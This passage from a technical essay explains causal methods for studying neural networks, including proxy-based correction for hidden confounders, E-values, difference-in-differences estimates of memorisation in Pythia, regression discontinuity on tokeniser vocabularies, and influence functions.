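The numbers on the right are the observable shares of all questions that turn the feature on, get a warning, and have a medical tag (0.325) or a non-medical one (0.085). Solving gives a = 0.405 and b = 0.005. Repeating the calculation without the warning condition shows that medical questions with the feature on make up 0.45 of the total, so their warning rate is 0.405/0.45 = 0.9. With the feature off, the rate for medical questions is 0.045/0.05, also 0.9. Non-medical questions have a warning rate of 0.1 whether the feature is on or off, so no false effect remains.

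This works only if the assumed error rate is right. Someone who believed the tag was 90% accurate would still find an effect of 0.44. Kuroki and Pearl (2014), in *Measurement bias and effect restoration in causal inference*, derive conditions for recovering an effect from proxies, with and without an external study of the errors. Oktay, Atrey and Jensen (2019) take the information about errors from a second data set. A researcher could label a random sample of prompts by hand and compare the labels with the tags, but only if people can recognise the property by reading a prompt.

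### Two proxies in different roles

Proximal causal inference needs a second proxy but not the error rate. Let Z be a guess at the topic based on the same user's previous question, also right 80% of the time. Adjusting for both Z and W in the ordinary way still leaves a false effect of 0.40. Miao and colleagues found a way to use the two proxies that removes the bias completely. *An Introduction to Proximal Causal Learning* (Tchetgen Tchetgen, Ying and colleagues, 2020) extended this method to causes that change over time.

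In this method Z and W have different roles. Z may affect the suspected cause F, but any other connection between Z and the outcome must run through the hidden cause T. W may affect the outcome Y, but its connections with F and Z must run through T. In symbols,

Y ⫫ Z | F, T and W ⫫ (F, Z) | T

where ⫫ means "is independent of" and the variables after the bar are those we hold constant. T must also include every common cause of F and Y that the researcher hasn't measured, and F must take both values within each topic.

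For each combination of F and Z, the researcher can observe how often the tag is medical and how often the reply contains a warning:

| F | Z | P(W = 1) | P(Y = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.216 | 0.122 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.385 | 0.346 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.615 | 0.654 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.784 | 0.878 |

The share of medical questions rises from row to row, and P(W = 1) and P(Y = 1) rise with it. In all four rows, P(Y = 1) = −1/6 + 4/3 × P(W = 1). If turning the feature on raised the chance of a warning by 0.1, the two rows with F = 1 would lie 0.1 above the line through the two rows with F = 0. They lie on that line, so F has no effect.

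The general method replaces this line with a bridge function h, which gives each value of W a number such that the averages reproduce the outcome:

E(Y | f, z) = Σ_w h(f, w) P(w | f, z)

Here h(0) = −1/6 and h(1) = 7/6, whether the feature is on or off. These numbers can't be probabilities. Their purpose is to stretch a tag that is right 80% of the time until it matches warnings that follow the topic 90% of the time. Among medical questions, for instance, the average of h is 0.8 × 7/6 + 0.2 × (−1/6) = 0.9, which is the true warning rate. To find what would happen if someone set F, we average h over all questions, half of which have a medical tag:

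P(Y = 1 | do(F = f)) = 0.5 × (−1/6) + 0.5 × 7/6 = 0.5

The answer is the same for f = 0 and f = 1. The calculation used only observable quantities and did not require knowing how accurate either proxy is.

If the relationships are linear, two ordinary regressions are enough. One predicts W from F and Z, and the other predicts Y from F and the predicted W. The coefficient of F in the regression for Y is the effect, which is 0 here. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Automating the Selection of Proxy Variables of Unmeasured Confounders*, give an equivalent formula from Kuroki and Pearl. When all the variables have the same variance, as they do here, it uses only their correlations r:

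effect = (r_FY × r_WZ − r_FW × r_YZ) / (r_WZ − r_FW × r_FZ)

In the example, r_FY = 0.64, r_WZ = 0.36 and the other three are 0.48, so the numerator is 0.64 × 0.36 − 0.48 × 0.48 = 0.

The proxies also have to vary enough to track the hidden cause, a requirement called completeness. Formally, for a given F, the only function v(T) that averages to zero at every value of Z must be zero itself. If the variables have a fixed number of values, Z and W each need at least as many values as T, so two yes-or-no proxies can't correct for a topic with five values that matter. Researchers can tell from the data whether Z and W are associated at each value of F, but not how many values T has. Miao and colleagues show that if Z has too few values, a researcher can sometimes still test whether F has any effect by checking whether the variation in W accounts for all the variation in Y, much as in the table.

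Even valid proxies can give unstable answers. For F = 1, the method takes a weighted average of the two warning rates, 0.654 and 0.878, but the weights are 1.69 and −0.69. One weight is negative because both groups contain more medical questions than the whole population, so the method extrapolates. An error of one percentage point in the rate for Z = 0 changes the answer by 1.7 points. If both proxies were right only 60% of the time, the weights would be 5.83 and −4.83, and the same error would change the answer by almost six points. The problem gets worse with more complicated variables, because the researcher has to estimate an entire function h from noisy averages.

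*PROXIMALFM* (Muller, Kharel and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by training a transformer on simulated data sets with known effects. The transformer then estimates the effect in a new data set in a single pass. It outperformed other methods most when confounding was strong and the proxies were weak. The data provide the least information in those cases, so the estimates there probably depend most on the kinds of data used in the simulations.

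### Proxies that share their errors

Nobody appears to have published a study applying proximal causal inference to the activations of a trained network. The same arithmetic works there, but proxies that meet the conditions are hard to find.

The obvious candidates for the two proxies are two probes for the topic, both trained on the network's activations. An unusual phrase that causes an error in one will often cause an error in the other. In the example, two proxies with independent errors agree on 68% of questions. Suppose that two probes, each 80% accurate, share enough errors to agree on 75%. Their correlation is then 0.5 instead of 0.36, and the formula gives a false effect of 0.33. If they share all their errors, the false effect is 0.53, the same as with a single proxy. F also comes from the same activations and may respond to the same phrase, so in practice W and F would remain dependent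 even within a topic.

The same problem arises when the proxies come from text instead of activations. Chen, Bhattacharya and Keith (2024), in *Proximal Causal Inference with Text Data*, studied medical treatments for which the hidden common cause is an illness missing from the structured records. They asked language models to guess from doctors' and nurses' notes whether each patient had the illness, and used the guesses as Z and W. Two guesses from the same note violate the independence condition because the note's wording affects both. They therefore took the guesses from two separate documents, such as a nurse's notes and a report on a heart scan, and used only documents from before the treatment.

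In a simulation with a true effect of 1.3, using separate texts for the two proxies gave estimates of 1.304 with one classifier and 1.343 with two. Using the same text for both proxies gave 1.430 and 1.407, and neither confidence interval contained the true value. Chen and colleagues then used real hospital notes and diagnoses but simulated the treatments and outcomes, so the true effect was again known. In all three settings they highlight, the bias was higher when the language model Flan-T5 processed both documents than when a second model, OLMo, processed one of them. They suggest that Flan-T5 may have relied on its pretraining and produced similar outputs whatever the note contained.

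Because they knew the true diagnoses, they could also measure the shared errors directly. They used an odds ratio, which here is the odds that one guess is "yes" when the other is "yes", divided by the odds when the other is "no". A value of 1 means no association. With the true diagnosis held constant, the odds ratio was 1.6 to 2.4 when one model made both guesses and 1.1 to 1.3 when two models made one each. Using separate documents is evidently not enough to make the errors independent if the same model reads both. Two probes on one network may also share errors, because they rely on the same earlier layers.

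In practice the diagnosis is unknown, so Chen and colleagues propose a rougher check. They calculate the odds ratio between the proxies without holding the hidden cause constant, and go ahead only if its 95% confidence interval lies entirely between 1 and an upper limit, set at 2. A ratio near 1 suggests that at least one proxy carries little information about the hidden cause. A very high ratio suggests that the proxies share something else as well. The two highlighted combinations that passed had low bias. One that failed used radiology and nursing notes. The researchers read some of these notes and found that an unrecorded condition such as lung cancer could shape both kinds. In another that failed, the guesses about high blood pressure were only 49% and 52% accurate.

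There is more reason to doubt the upper limit than the lower one. The proxies in the topic example are valid, but their odds ratio is (0.34 × 0.34)/(0.16 × 0.16), or about 4.5, so a check with an upper limit of 2 would reject them. If the hidden cause is present in half the cases and two independent proxies are equally accurate, the check rejects them once their accuracy exceeds about 71%. A limit of 2 therefore suits weak proxies. Chen and colleagues leave the limit to the analyst's knowledge of the field, and anyone using probes with accuracies above 90% would need a much higher one.

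### Where a network's proxies could come from

The prompt affects both F and Y, so any proxy taken from the prompt may share a cause with them other than the topic. Proxies taken from material the network doesn't see are safer, such as the tags, or the user's previous question if they asked it in a separate conversation that the model can't access. Records of where each prompt came from might also work.

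Epidemiologists sometimes use the order of events to justify their proxies. To study whether air pollution sends people to hospital, they can use pollution measured after the hospital visits as Z and visits from before the pollution as W, because the future can't affect the past. *Efficient estimation of average treatment effects with unmeasured confounding and proxies* (2025) recommends such designs because the conditions are untestable. This design wouldn't work within a single conversation with a chatbot. An earlier reply is part of the input to the next one, so it may affect F directly and can't serve as W. A later activation can't serve as Z, because by then the model has read its own reply.

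Other units in the same layer as F meet some of the requirements for W, but not all. *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (2019) points out that in a system with many causes, each of the others can act as a proxy of this type. W is allowed to affect the outcome, and units in one layer can't affect one another within a forward pass. But the method also requires the topic to be the only thing F and W share, and two units in a layer respond to many of the same details of the prompt. A researcher would still need a Z that has no effect of its own on the output, which is hard to find among the units of the same network.

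More fundamentally, T has to contain all the common causes. Because the prompt determines F, holding them all constant may leave no variation in F to compare. If T is only the topic, the wording that makes F vary may be a confounder too, and proxies for the topic can't correct for that. The method would be most convincing where a researcher had good reason to think the variation within a topic was irrelevant to the output, for example because it came from random formatting changes known not to affect the output.

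### Working with doubtful proxies

In *Adaptive Proximal Causal Inference with Some Invalid Proxies*, Rakshit, Shi and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2023) try to relax the requirement that every proxy be valid, warning that a single invalid one can severely bias the usual estimates. Their method relies on agreement between candidate proxies. For each candidate Z, they measure how strongly it predicts Y and how strongly it predicts W, with F and the other candidates held constant. A valid candidate is related to both only through the hidden cause, so the ratio of the two strengths is the same for every valid candidate. In the topic example, this ratio is the slope of 4/3. A candidate that affects Y directly will usually have a different ratio.

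In one example, four candidates predict W with strengths 1, 2, 3 and 4, and predict Y with strengths 1, 2, 3 and 8. The ratios of Y to W are 1, 1, 1 and 2, so the last candidate looks invalid. If the strengths for Y are 1, 2, 6 and 8, the ratios are 1, 1, 2 and 2, and the data can't show which pair is valid. This kind of voting works only if invalid candidates don't agree with one another. Ten probes on the same layer could all have the same flaw and outvote the one good proxy.

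Xie and colleagues also select proxies from the data, using patterns of correlation that valid proxies must produce in a linear system. Their method allows several hidden causes but assumes that the number is known, and each additional hidden cause requires another Z and another W. *Spatiotemporal Proximal Causal Inference under Hidden Confounding and Interference* (Faruque, Ravi and Wang, 2026) uses neural networks to learn the proxies, with a penalty that discourages dependences that valid proxies must not have. The experiments used only synthetic data. No penalty calculated from recorded data can guarantee that the proxies are valid, because validity depends on the hidden cause, which was not recorded.

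*Proximal Balancing for Causal Effect Estimation under Unmeasured Confounding* (Jung, 2026) avoids assigning roles in advance. The method divides a large proxy, such as a medical image, into blocks and uses all but one to build a short summary of each case. Treated and untreated cases with similar summaries should be comparable, and the remaining block is used to check this. That block must not affect the treatment. If nobody knows which block meets this condition, the method tries several and takes the most common answer. This would suit activations, which have thousands of coordinates without obvious roles. However, F must vary among prompts with the same summary, and it may not if the summary is built from the activations that determine F.

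### When the outcome has no noise of its own

Determinism has been an obstacle so far, but it can also help. In *Kernel Single Proxy Control for Deterministic Confounding*, Xu and Gretton (2023) show that a single proxy can be enough to correct for a hidden cause if that cause and the suspected cause together determine the outcome exactly. The outcome then takes the place of Z.

Suppose that Y = 2F + 3U, where U is a hidden cause, and that the proxy is W = U + noise. Then U = (Y − 2F)/3, so a regression that predicts W from F and Y will have a coefficient of −2/3 for F and 1/3 for Y. Dividing the first coefficient by the second and reversing the sign gives 2, the true effect of F, even though nobody has observed U or measured the noise in W.

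A network's output scores are an exact function of its input, which suits the method, but U would have to include everything in the prompt that affects the output other than through F, and W would have to be informative about all of it, which a topic label is not. Counting the unexplained part of Y as part of the hidden cause does not solve this because, as Xu and Gretton note, the proxy then carries no information about that part. They also require the proxy to track U at each value of F separately. This fails if the prompt determines F, since prompts with F = 1 provide no information about patterns that occur only among prompts with F = 0.

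The method can go badly wrong in the topic example, where warnings differ from the topic in 10% of cases. If we ignore this difference and substitute Y for Z in the correlation formula, the estimated effect is −1, as if turning the feature on would prevent every warning. Xu and Gretton obtained reasonable estimates in simulations that violated their assumption. They also proved that if the noise never exceeds M, the bias is at most M times a constant that grows as the outcome becomes less informative about the hidden cause. For a yes-or-no output that often departs from the topic, this bound is too loose to be useful.

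### Negative controls

A proxy that isn't good enough to correct for confounding may still help detect it. Researchers then use the proxy as a negative control, a variable they already know lacks a causal relation to F or to Y. Negative controls are older than proximal inference, and Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues note that earlier papers called Z a negative control exposure and W a negative control outcome.

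Xie and colleagues give the example of flu vaccination. People who look after their health may be more likely to get vaccinated and less likely to end up in hospital with flu, whether or not the vaccine works. Hospital stays for injuries are a negative control outcome, since a flu vaccine can't prevent injuries. If vaccinated people also have fewer of these stays, they differ from unvaccinated people in some way other than the vaccine. Attendance at annual check-ups is a negative control exposure, because a check-up doesn't itself prevent flu.

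In the topic example, the feature can't affect a tag that the user chose, yet the tag is medical in 74% of cases when the feature is on and 26% when it is off. This difference of 0.48 must come from the topic. The guess Z can't affect the warning either, yet they show the same difference of 0.48. Neither difference is enough to work out how much of the original 0.64 is spurious. Multiplying the two and dividing by the correlation between the proxies gives 0.48 × 0.48/0.36 = 0.64, so all of the original difference is spurious. This calculation is another form of the proximal correction and depends on the same conditions. Detecting that some confounding exists requires much weaker assumptions.

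Negative controls for a network are easier to find than a valid pair of proxies. In the study of skin lesions, an image's position in the archive was in effect a negative control, because no classifier had access to it. A second network can provide another. Suppose a feature in one model predicts that model's refusals. The feature can't affect the refusals of a separate model that receives the same prompts. If it predicts them almost as well, then properties of the prompts can produce a correlation of that size even when the feature has no effect. The feature may still affect refusals in its own model, since the other model may contain a similar feature that affects refusals there.

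A negative control that shows no association is only mildly reassuring, because it may not share the hidden cause in question or may be measured too poorly to reveal it. For example, injuries would be little help in detecting a confounder that affects only infections, and refusals would be little help in detecting any confounder if the model hardly ever refuses.

### How strong would the hidden cause have to be?

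When there is no usable proxy, a researcher can use sensitivity analysis. This means working out how strongly a hidden cause would have to be related to F and Y to produce the whole correlation, then judging whether such a cause is plausible. *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research* (VanderWeele and Ding, 2017) describes a version that makes no assumption about the number of hidden causes or the values they take.

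It uses risk ratios. A warning has probability 0.82 when the feature is on and 0.18 when it is off, so the risk ratio is RR = 0.82/0.18 = 4.56. Let R₁ be the number of times likelier a warning is for medical questions than for others, and R₂ the number of times likelier a question is to be medical when the feature is on than when it is off. The largest risk ratio that the topic alone could produce is

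B = R₁R₂ / (R₁ + R₂ − 1)

In the example, R₁ and R₂ are both 0.9/0.1 = 9, so B = 81/17 = 4.76. This exceeds 4.56, so the topic's two ninefold associations are enough to explain the whole correlation. If we had reason to believe that neither association was more than threefold, B would be 9/5 = 1.8, and the remaining effect would have to be at least 4.56/1.8 = 2.53. The formula can therefore put a lower limit on an effect as well as test whether one exists.

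The E-value summarises this in one number. It is the smallest strength that would be enough if R₁ and R₂ were equal. Setting both to E and B to the observed risk ratio gives E²/(2E − 1) = RR, and the solution is

E = RR + √(RR(RR − 1))

For the topic example, E = 4.56 + 4.02 = 8.58. If one association is weaker than 8.58, the other must be stronger. For risk ratios below 1, the researcher takes the reciprocal before applying the formula.

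VanderWeele and Ding apply the E-value to a study in which babies fed only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infections as babies fed only breast milk. The E-value is 7.26, or 3.0 for the lower end of the confidence interval. They consider this reasonably strong evidence, because only substantial confounding beyond the factors the study had already held constant could explain the association away. The topic example has an even higher E-value, although its true effect is zero.

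Whether an E-value counts as high depends on how strong common causes tend to be in the field, and in neural networks they can be very strong. If a yes-or-no property holds for half the inputs, and a feature matches it with 99% accuracy in both directions, the property is 99 times as likely when the feature is on as when it is off. The probes for a subject's grammatical number in Sharma and colleagues' networks were at least that accurate. An E-value of 8 or 9 would impress an epidemiologist, but it is much less impressive when a single word in the prompt can almost determine both the feature and the output.

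The E-value has the advantage that it doesn't keep growing as data accumulate. VanderWeele and Ding compare two findings on breastfeeding. For childhood leukaemia, the risk ratio was 0.80 and the p-value was below 0.001. For ovarian cancer, the odds ratio was 0.5 and the p-value was 0.006. The leukaemia result has the smaller p-value, but its E-value is only 1.8, compared with 3.4 for ovarian cancer, so a much weaker confounder could explain it away. Researchers who can run a model on a million prompts will get a tiny p-value for almost any correlation, so they need a separate measure of how well an association withstands confounding.

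The E-value also depends on which outcome is counted. Suppose a model refuses 50% of prompts when a feature is off and 90% when it is on. The risk ratio for refusal is 1.8, with an E-value of 3.0. But compliance falls from 50% to 10%, a fivefold change with an E-value of 9.5. Both E-values are correct, because the first concerns a hidden cause's association with refusal and the second its association with compliance. Reporting only the larger one makes a study's evidence look stronger than it is.

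*Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) calculates E-values for superficial cues that influence language models when they compare two entities. The order in which the prompt mentions the entities had an E-value of 3.28 in Qwen3-1.7B, which corresponds to a risk ratio of about 1.9. The E-values for the entities' popularity and for how often words occur together were only about 1.1 to 1.6, so a weak hidden cause could explain these associations. These results concern the models' behaviour, not their internal features. Randomly swapping the two names is a better way to test the effect of order, because it removes the need to speculate about confounders. Popularity can't be randomly assigned in this way, so its low E-values are informative.

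*A Bayesian Reinterpretation of Cornfield-Type Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) treats the E-value as a threshold and calculates the probability that confounding exceeds it, which the E-value alone doesn't provide. The result depends on the researcher's prior assumption about confounding, which in medicine is often little more than a guess. With an open network, researchers could base that assumption on measurements of how strongly many known properties of prompts are associated with the feature and with the output. If these associations often exceed the threshold, those of an unknown property may well exceed it too.

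## Natural experiments in the training of a single network

Proxies and sensitivity analysis help with a hidden common cause, whereas a natural experiment largely avoids the problem. Training a network can provide natural experiments because software shuffles the documents beforehand and engineers cut lists off at round numbers. One group of researchers has used both the shuffling and the cutoffs to measure how training affected a particular model without retraining it.

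### The model that nobody trained

Suppose a language model was trained on a certain news article and now predicts its wording well. To find out how much the article itself contributed, we would compare the model with a second one that had the same training except for that article, but that second model doesn't exist.

Statisticians describe this situation with potential outcomes, the results that the same case would have under each possible treatment. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, write Y_c(x; g) for how well the model at checkpoint c predicts a text x if it trained on x at step g, and Y_c(x; ∞) for how well it would predict x if it never trained on it. The effect for one text is

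τ = Y_c(x; g) − Y_c(x; ∞)

Counterfactual memorisation is the difference between how well a model predicts a text after training on it and how well it would have predicted that text otherwise, measured by the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the text. We can never observe the second outcome for a text the model trained on, so we cannot estimate the effect on a single text without strong assumptions. The average effect over many texts is easier to estimate, because the model's predictions on other texts can substitute for the missing outcome.

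Training more models seems the obvious remedy, but besides its cost it answers a different question. Networks start from random weights and read their data in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different models. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, consider any method that predicts a retrained model's output f from its training data. If the prediction is f̂, its expected squared error has two parts:

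E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + E[(f − E[f])²]

A better method can shrink the first part. The second part is the variation between training runs, and knowing more about the data cannot reduce it. Averaging many models trained with the article and many trained without it therefore gives the typical effect for that architecture and training recipe. But an author suing over one product, or a researcher trying to explain one model's behaviour, needs the effect in that model.

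The average can also miss important effects. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained networks on a small curve-fitting task. Removing one data point shifted the average prediction at a test location only modestly, but made predictions there vary much more between runs.

A researcher with the full training recipe could repeat the original run with the same starting weights and data order, leaving out only the article. Ilyas and Engstrom call this the single-model setting. Any difference between the two resulting models is then an effect of the article on this model, but each new question requires another complete training run.

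### Comparing changes instead of levels

A second group of texts can sometimes replace the second model. The simplest method is to compare the model's average score on a group of texts it trained on with its average score on held-out texts, which it never trained on. This comparison is fair if the texts were assigned to the two groups at random. But developers often prepare the groups differently, for example by removing duplicates only from the training texts, so one group may be easier to predict even before training.

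Lesci and colleagues therefore use difference-in-differences, a method from econometrics that compares how much each group's score changed. If Ȳ is the average over a group, the estimate is

τ̂ = [Ȳ_c(g) − Ȳ_{g−1}(g)] − [Ȳ_c(∞) − Ȳ_{g−1}(∞)]

where g − 1 is the last step before the model trains on the batch. Here is an invented example, with scores in nats, the unit of natural logarithms, averaged over the word pieces in each text:

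| | Before training on the batch | At a later checkpoint | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained batch | −2.50 | −2.20 | +0.30 |
| Held-out batch | −2.55 | −2.40 | +0.15 |

The estimated effect is 0.30 − 0.15 = 0.15 nats, which multiplies the typical probability of a word piece by e^0.15, or 1.16. Comparing only the later scores would give 0.20, because the trained batch was 0.05 easier to begin with. Looking only at the trained batch would give 0.30, half of which comes from the model's general improvement.

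The method needs two assumptions. The first, parallel trends, is that if the model had not trained on the batch, the batch's average score would have changed by as much as that of the held-out texts. In the example, it would have reached −2.35. Researchers can't verify this directly because the model did train on the batch, but they can check whether the two groups' scores changed by similar amounts between earlier checkpoints. The second assumption, no anticipation, is that training on a batch has no effect before it happens. This assumption can fail in economics, where people may react to a tax before it comes into force, but it holds here because a batch can't affect a network that hasn't yet trained on it.

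Parallel trends holds if random shuffling makes both groups random samples of the same text. It can also hold without random sampling, because a constant gap between the groups cancels out. It fails when the groups would have improved at different rates anyway. This could happen, for example, if the trained batch contains a lot of computer code, the held-out batch is mostly prose, and the model is learning code quickly at this stage. If the trained batch would have improved by 0.25 anyway, the true effect is 0.05 and the estimate is three times that.

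Comparing changes is often more precise too, because a text that is hard to predict at one checkpoint is usually hard at the next. If the correlation between a text's scores before and after is 0.9 in both groups and the groups are the same size, the variance of the estimate is a fifth of that of the simple comparison. If the correlation is below 0.5, the simple comparison is more precise.

### What the Pythia models retained

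This method requires regular checkpoints and the training data in the order the model saw it, both of which are available for the Pythia models. Lesci and colleagues studied six of these models, with 70 million to 12 billion weights. Each training step used 1,024 sequences of about 2,000 word pieces, and the main analysis covered the 95,000 steps of the first pass through the data. The researchers scored 14,300 training sequences and 2,000 held-out ones at 96 checkpoints. They arranged the estimates in a grid by when the model trained on each group of texts and when they measured the effect, and they call this grid a memorisation profile.

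The models generally predicted a group of texts better at the first checkpoint after training on it than they would have without that training. This immediate effect was larger early in training, when the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, was high. In the smallest model, the effect did not last to later checkpoints. The effects were stronger and lasted longer in larger models, levelling off about 25,000 steps after the model had read the texts. By the end of the first pass through the training data, many groups no longer had a statistically significant effect, and the most recently read groups had the largest effects.

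Lesci and colleagues suggest that large updates imprint new text strongly but also overwrite what came before, while the small updates near the end do less of both. This is plausible, but the learning rate fell through most of the run, so these data can't separate its effect from that of a text's position.

The estimates are also fairly coarse. The checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so an "immediate" effect may already have faded for up to 999 steps. Each group contributed only about 100 sequences, so a non-significant effect may still be real. When Lesci and colleagues instead counted how often the model's top guess for the next word piece was right, they mostly missed the immediate effect that the log-probabilities revealed in the model with 410 million weights. They think such differences in measurement may explain why Pythia's developers found no relation between a text's position in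 training and its memorisation. They did not check their estimates directly by retraining a model without one of the groups, so the case for the estimates depends on the shuffling.

The lasting trace that recent texts leave in a model makes another natural experiment possible. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an unfamiliar model derives from a known training run. It correlates the probabilities the model gives to texts from the run with the order in which the run used those texts. If the developer shuffled the data and the model is independent of the run, any correlation is due to chance, whatever the texts are about. Comparing the observed correlation with those for random reorderings gives an exact p-value.

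Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models that other people had made by further training Pythia and OLMo models. The p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. A separately trained Pythia model of the same size, which had read its data in a different order, showed almost no correlation. Similar behaviour would be a less reliable sign that one model came from another, because they found that independent models trained on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its descendant. Their test establishes that one training run affected another model, but it doesn't measure how much.

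### An arbitrary cutoff in a vocabulary

Language models read text as subwords from a fixed vocabulary. If the vocabulary contains "hello", the model reads it as one unit, and otherwise it may read "he" followed by "llo". In *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025) estimated how much a subword's presence in the vocabulary changes the probability that a trained model gives to the same characters. They prove that its presence would make no difference in a perfect model. We can't measure the effect by comparing strings inside and outside the vocabulary, because the ones inside are generally more common.

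The way designers build vocabularies allows a better comparison. Byte-pair encoding, a widely used procedure, starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new subword. This produces a ranked list, and the designer keeps the first K entries, for example 32,000. The subwords ranked 31,990 and 32,010 are about equally common, but only the first is included in the vocabulary. Regression discontinuity, a design from 1960, compares cases just above and just below such a cutoff.

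The method's main assumption, continuity, is that the average log-probability of the strings would change smoothly with rank if the vocabulary had no cutoff at K. Under this assumption, a sudden jump at K must come from being in the vocabulary. The assumption would fail if something else also changed at exactly that rank, which is unlikely because the designer fixes the vocabulary size in advance and without regard to particular subwords.

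Lesci and colleagues measured the jump by fitting

Y = α + β × rank/1000 + ψW + error

where Y is a string's average log-probability across the contexts in which it appears, and W is 1 if the subword is in the vocabulary and 0 if it isn't. The terms α and β describe the smooth trend, and ψ is the jump. They used a window of 5,000 subwords around the cutoff.

In a model with 57 million weights and a vocabulary of 32,000, the average log-probability was −7.72 for strings just inside the vocabulary and −10.60 for those just outside. The effect of being in the vocabulary is the difference, 2.88 nats, which makes a string about 18 times as probable. The effect was 2.51 nats with WordPiece, a procedure that favours pairs that occur together more often than their separate frequencies would suggest. In a model with 850 million weights, the effect was about 1 nat, or a factor of 2.7. It was similar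 in a model with 340 million weights, so greater size may not remove the effect completely.

A model that starts training by giving every subword equal probability assigns a string a log-probability at least ln(32,000), or 10.4 nats, higher when the string is one subword than when it is split into two. In the small model, this effect dropped sharply over the first 2,000 steps, as expected, but then, more surprisingly, slowly grew again while the model's predictions were improving.

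The estimate was unstable with fewer than 500 subwords in the window but settled once there were at least 1,000 on each side, and more flexible curves gave similar results to straight lines. Lesci and colleagues also excluded subwords that form part of longer ones in the vocabulary, because the treatment of one subword would otherwise affect the outcome of another. For example, adding "hello" means that "he" appears less often as a separate unit.

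The estimate is a local effect, so it applies to subwords ranked near the cutoff and may not hold for a very common word such as "the". Lesci and colleagues suggest that it extends further because the fitted lines were almost flat. However, the effect was smaller with a vocabulary of 8,000, where the strings near the cutoff are more common, which is a reason to be cautious about extending it.

The method can in principle measure the effect in a finished model, but it needs the part of the ranked list that the designer discarded, which developers usually don't publish. Lesci and colleagues therefore built a list of 320,000 subwords, shortened it, and trained their own models. With this setup, they could have checked some estimates directly by training a second model with a slightly longer vocabulary and comparing the same strings in both, but they do not report such a comparison.

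### Estimating the effect of removing an example

Both designs give averages over groups of texts or subwords. Influence functions promise more, since they estimate how removing any single training example would change any output. They start from the weights θ that training produced on N examples. Removing example z should change them by approximately

θ₋z − θ ≈ (1/N) H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

where ∇ℓ(z) is the gradient of the model's error on z, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average error over all examples. Multiplying this change by the gradient of an output gives the predicted change in that output. Like attribution patching, the method replaces an experiment with a straight-line approximation, but the thing that varies is the importance of a training example instead of an activation.

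For example, a model with a single weight θ fits the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 by minimising the average of ½(θ − z)². The best θ is their mean, 4. The second derivative is 1 and the gradient for z = 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, so the formula predicts that removing 10 changes θ by −6/4 = −1.5, to 2.5. The mean of the other three numbers is 2. The error is large because one example is a quarter of the data. With 1,000 numbers, the predicted change would be wrong by only 0.1%.

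The formula assumes that the error has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. Language models satisfy neither condition. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, therefore treats the score as the trained model's response to giving an example more weight, rather than as a prediction of what retraining without it would produce. Mlodozeniec and colleagues justify influence functions differently. They prove that, under certain conditions, the functions approximate the result of following an example's effect through every step of a very long training run. Their proof concerns the range of models that training could produce, rather than one particular finished model.

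Ilyas and Engstrom removed one source of error by calculating the gradient exactly, working back through every training step. They checked the predictions by leaving out random sets of examples and retraining with the same starting weights and data order. With 1% of the data missing, the rank correlation between predicted and actual errors was 0.96 for an image classifier, compared with 0.25 for earlier approximations. They also fine-tuned the language model Gemma-2B, training it further on a smaller data set. The correlation there was 0.97, and the earlier methods did no better than guessing.

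These results suggest that a straight line is good enough for small removals, and that the earlier methods failed mainly because they approximated its slope badly. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the earlier methods, which are designed to predict the average over many runs. The exact method also became less accurate as the share of data removed grew towards 20%. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), one such gradient is enough to predict the effect of removing any subset of the data. But each output requires its own gradient, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. The training procedure must also respond smoothly to small changes in the data, and many standard procedures do not. Only someone who can replay the training can use the method, and the test on Gemma covered fine-tuning, not the much longer original training.

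Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested the cheaper approximations on language models that they trained from scratch on up to 5.6 billion word pieces. They chose a property, such as the use of reflexive pronouns, and trained one model on the whole corpus and another without the sentences that have the property. They kept the test questions that only the first model answered correctly. For each question, they then checked how many of the ten training sentences with the highest influence scores had the property. The table gives the best results for the models trained on the most data:

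| Property | Example | Top ten sentences with the property |
|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier | There are few cars | Up to 86% |
| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? | Up to 51% |
| Words that need a negation | I'm not playing anymore | Up to 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself | 30% |
| Facts, mixed corpus | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | Up to 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | Up to 26% |

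A standard keyword search did better on reflexive pronouns, where all its results had the property, and equally well on questions. It did worse on the rest. The scores in the table also come from comparing each correct sentence with an incorrect version of it, which someone investigating an ordinary output wouldn't have. For reflexive pronouns and negation, the correct sentence alone was not enough.

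A low percentage doesn't necessarily mean the influence scores are wrong. For facts learned from Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two things that the fact connects, such as Warsaw without Poland. The models may have learned from such sentences. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences that supported the facts, the share of facts the models knew fell by less than 4 percentage points, from about 20%. Their test shows whether the high-scoring sentences are the ones a person would expect, but not what would happen if someone removed them. They also trained each model only once, so we don't know how much the scores would vary between runs.

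### Proving that a model trained on a text

All these methods require the researcher to know what was in the training data. An author who suspects that a company trained a model on their book usually doesn't know whether the book was included. Researchers use membership inference to try to determine this from the model's behaviour, typically by checking whether the model gives the text an unusually high probability.

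Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that such a score can't serve as proof because nobody can say how often it would lead to a false accusation. That would require knowing what score the text would get if the model had not been trained on it, which is again the missing potential outcome. Outsiders can't train a version of the model without the text, and they don't know what else was in the training data.

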